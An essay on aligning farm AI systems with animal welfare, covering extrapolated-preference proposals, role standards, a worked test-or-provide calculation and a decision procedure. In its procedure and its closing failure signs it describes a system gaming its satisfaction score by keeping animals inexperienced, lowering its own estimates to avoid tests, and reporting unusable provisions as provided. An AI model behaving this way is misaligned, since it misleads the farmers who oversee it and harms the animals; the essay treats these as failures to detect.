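Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed giving a superintelligent AI the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that it extrapolates only the wishes of living humans, so animals count only as far as those humans would care about them. He compares this with extrapolating only men's wishes and hoping that men, after enough thought, would treat women fairly, a risk few women would accept.

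Moret proposes including every sentient being, present and future, in the value learner's target. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind and work out what that model would want with more knowledge and better reasoning, without changing the animals themselves. One objection is that animals can't reflect on their goals. Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that the extrapolation would supply the missing abilities in both cases.

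In a barn, this would remove most of the reward for keeping heifers ignorant, because the extrapolation adds the knowledge they could not gain there. But nobody could check the result. A farmer can put a heifer on grass for six weeks and watch what she does, but no observation would show what she would want if she could think like a philosopher. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look like. Rosati's objection about fully informed people also seems stronger here, since it is hard to see why a model of a cow that can reason should have authority over a cow that has never reasoned in that way.

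Moret's treatment of future animals is more directly useful on a farm. He proposes that an AI act at each moment for the beings that exist at that moment, and include new ones once they exist. An AI that aimed to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create huge numbers of digital minds with very simple wants, whose satisfaction would outweigh everyone else's. A farm system with that goal could similarly breed cattle that are content with very little. Anima International mentions a more extreme version, in which people engineer animals to enjoy life in factory farms. Under Moret's rule, the contentment of calves not yet conceived could not count as a reason to breed them. However, the rule protects those calves only if the beings already alive would, on reflection, care what kind of calves come next.

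Moret does not conclude that anyone should carry out his proposal. An attempt that went slightly wrong could create many minds and misjudge their suffering, and opposition to the plan could leave animals worse off than a more modest plan would. He asks for less in his later work. *AI Alignment* (2025), which he wrote with Peter Singer and two other colleagues, argues that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so does not involve significant costs. In a 2026 reply to critics, summarised on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, the same four accept that the right degree of alignment with animal welfare depends on what the AI is for. By that reasoning, a system that controls a herd's gates should meet a higher standard than a general chatbot.

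### Whether preferences should be the target at all

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think it is a mistake to make anyone's preferences the target. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence about what matters to someone. They accept that learning a reward function works in narrow settings, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one thing off against another. On a farm, the choice between two kinds of bedding is similarly narrow. Deciding how to rear a calf is much broader, because it shapes the preferences a learner would later observe.

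Informed preferences may be a partial solution. If someone's preferences change only because she has learned something, a system can aim at what she would want once informed. This works less well if her surroundings have changed what she values, because her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones. Sen and Nussbaum describe preferences that adapt to oppressive conditions. For heifers, it is again unclear whether a summer on grass teaches them what they like or changes what they like.

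Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a system with the standards of its role. For a general assistant, these include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, letting the user's values grow without manipulating or restricting them, and respecting other people. On a farm, the closest role is that of a good stockperson, who would not keep heifers ignorant to make them easier to please. Role standards can rule this out without any calculation, even if a badly chosen score would reward it.

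But the people affected are supposed to negotiate these standards, and cattle can't take part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to whoever a decision might harm most, which on a farm would usually be the animals. People would have to speak for them, using the choices of experienced animals as the best evidence. The industry's own habits could also become the standard. If rearing heifers indoors is normal, a system that follows the norms of dairy farming will rear them indoors. The role works best as a set of limits, such as bans on deliberate deprivation and on hiding uncertainty, with the choices of experienced animals guiding decisions within those limits.

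### An invented example of whether to test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pasture is worth 10 to a herd if its cows would value it once they had experienced it, and nothing otherwise. Providing it costs 4. From how similar cows have behaved elsewhere, the farmer estimates a 0.6 probability that his cows would value it. He can run a test first, which costs 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
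|---|---|---|
| Keep the cows in | None | 0 |
| Provide pasture without testing | 0.6 × 10 − 4 | 2 |
| Give the cows experience, run a perfect test and follow it | 0.6 × (10 − 4) − 1 | 2.6 |
| Test the cows without experience and follow the result | 0.6 × 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 1 | 0.08 |

The perfect test is worth its cost because it saves the farmer from paying for a field the cows would not use. The last row assumes that a test on inexperienced cows detects the value of pasture only 30% of the time and never gives a false positive. Acting on its results is barely better than doing nothing and much worse than providing pasture without testing.

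The farmer would do better to ignore a refusal from inexperienced cows. They would refuse pasture with probability 0.82, and a refusal lowers the probability that they would come to value it only from 0.6 to about 0.51. Providing pasture would still be worth about 1.1 on average. Since he should provide it whatever the result, he has wasted the 1 he spent on the test.

Tests after exposure are also imperfect, and with these numbers a test has to detect the value of pasture more than about 83% of the time to do better than providing pasture without testing. Two weeks on grass may be too little exposure to reach that rate, since the cows in Charlton's study still spent 92% of their time indoors afterwards.

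The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let V be the value of the option if experienced animals want it, C the cost of providing it, T the cost of a good test and p the probability that experienced animals want it:

- Provide the option without testing if p is above 1 − T/C.
- Leave it out if p is below T/(V − C).
- Test if p lies between the two.

For the invented herd, the limits are 0.75 and about 0.17, so testing is the best choice at 0.6. If the result will also guide the next two batches of calves, the test's cost per batch falls to a third, and testing is best up to about 0.92.

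The choice of standard affects the decision through V. The example gives pasture no value if experienced cows don't want it. But suppose pasture makes them healthier, and the farmer values that at 3 even for cows that would rather be indoors. Providing pasture without a test is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 − 4 = 3.2, more than the 2.6 from a perfect test. Someone who holds the species-typical standard will add this kind of benefit and so will more often provide pasture without testing. V also puts a cow's benefit and a farmer's money on one scale, and no experiment can determine the exchange rate between them.

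### A decision procedure

The procedure below uses experienced choice as its main guide, with health as a limit and the species list as a source of candidates. A person, such as the farmer or a vet, should carry out the first three steps, because a system that set its own probabilities could set them low to avoid a test.

1. Set the limits first. The system may not trade away health, deprive animals in order to keep them easy to please, or sell or breed animals to raise its score.
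2. Draw up a list of what members of the species usually need and estimate p for each item from animals that started out like these ones. For litter and hens p is high, so the farm can simply provide it.
3. Write down V, C and T, with the reasons for each, and use the rule to decide whether to provide, test or leave out.
4. Before any exposure, fix its length and conditions, the rule for stopping, and what will happen if the animals come to want the option.
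5. Begin with changes that neither an inexperienced nor an experienced animal would mind, such as an optional yard with the usual feed, and then widen the options.
6. Follow each experienced animal's settled choice unless it would do serious harm. Use the group's results to decide how to rear the next calves.
7. In every generation, rear some animals with experience of the main options, so that the farm can still tell what such animals choose.

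In step 6, a settled choice means more than the latest one. Most reward inference assumes that the individual already acts more or less optimally, but a heifer in her first week on grass does not. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer rewards from two kinds of learner, one whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero and one whose behaviour settles into the softmax rule. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that for others no guarantee is possible. A farm system therefore needs a defensible model of how heifers learn, or it should wait until their behaviour settles. An animal behind a shut gate cannot learn about the field, so neither model helps with her.

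The animals in a herd will also have different preferences. Faunalytics' *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* summarises an article that distinguishes working out what animals value from combining the values of many animals. Leaving both the barn and the field open avoids much of the problem of combining values, because each cow can choose for herself. The problem remains when one setting applies to the whole herd, such as the hour when the lights go off.

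### What recent systems can measure

Several recent systems could supply parts of this procedure, though they mostly measure behaviour. *A Computer Vision Pipeline for Individual-Level Behavior Analysis* (2025) tracks individual pigs in group housing on video and reports 93.3% identity preservation. The farm needs this kind of tracking to know how many hours each animal has spent outside. Even occasional mix-ups could credit one heifer with another's experience, so the farm would still want ear tags or a reader at the gate. *From Manual Observation to Automated Monitoring* (2026) uses automated monitoring to study how space affects play in group-housed dairy calves. Play gives evidence of welfare that does not depend on what a calf chooses.

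*MA-UITD* (2026) infers rewards from recorded social behaviour among several agents. Because cattle follow one another, such a method might help separate a heifer's interest in grass from her interest in staying with the group. It would still need records of animals that had been on grass.

Other work tests whether AI systems take animals into account at all. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, wrote 26 questions that test how language models reason about animal welfare. A small model they trained on about 3,000 artificial documents linking AI with compassion scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. A high score shows that a model can reason considerately about animals, but not that it can predict what a particular heifer would choose.

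### Signs that the procedure is failing

A farm can watch for the following:

- The herd's satisfaction score rises while the number of animals with experience of pasture falls. This is the pattern to expect from a system that benefits from inexperience.
- The system grows more certain that heifers dislike pasture, although none has been out. More footage from the barn cannot justify that.
- Cows that wait at the gate leave the herd sooner than others with similar health and milk production.
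- Exposure almost always ends in refusal. The weather and feed records may show that the trials were unfair.
- The animals seem to get what they choose but are lame, stop playing or develop repeated tongue movements.
- The system reports that it provides something the animals can't use, such as an empty dustbath or a gate that opens only in the rain.
- The estimate of p drops from year to year without a new test, because the system compares each barn-reared group with the one before.
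- The system's decisions on a fixed set of test cases change after a software update. The loss of trained-in compassion that Brazilek and Tidmarsh found is a reason to check.

If any of these appears, the farmer should take back decisions about rearing and gates from the system until he knows the cause. He can then put a small group of heifers on grass under conditions he chooses himself and compare what they do with what the system predicted. Someone with no stake in the farm's costs, such as an outside vet, should also see the results, because the farmer saves money if the heifers stay indoors.
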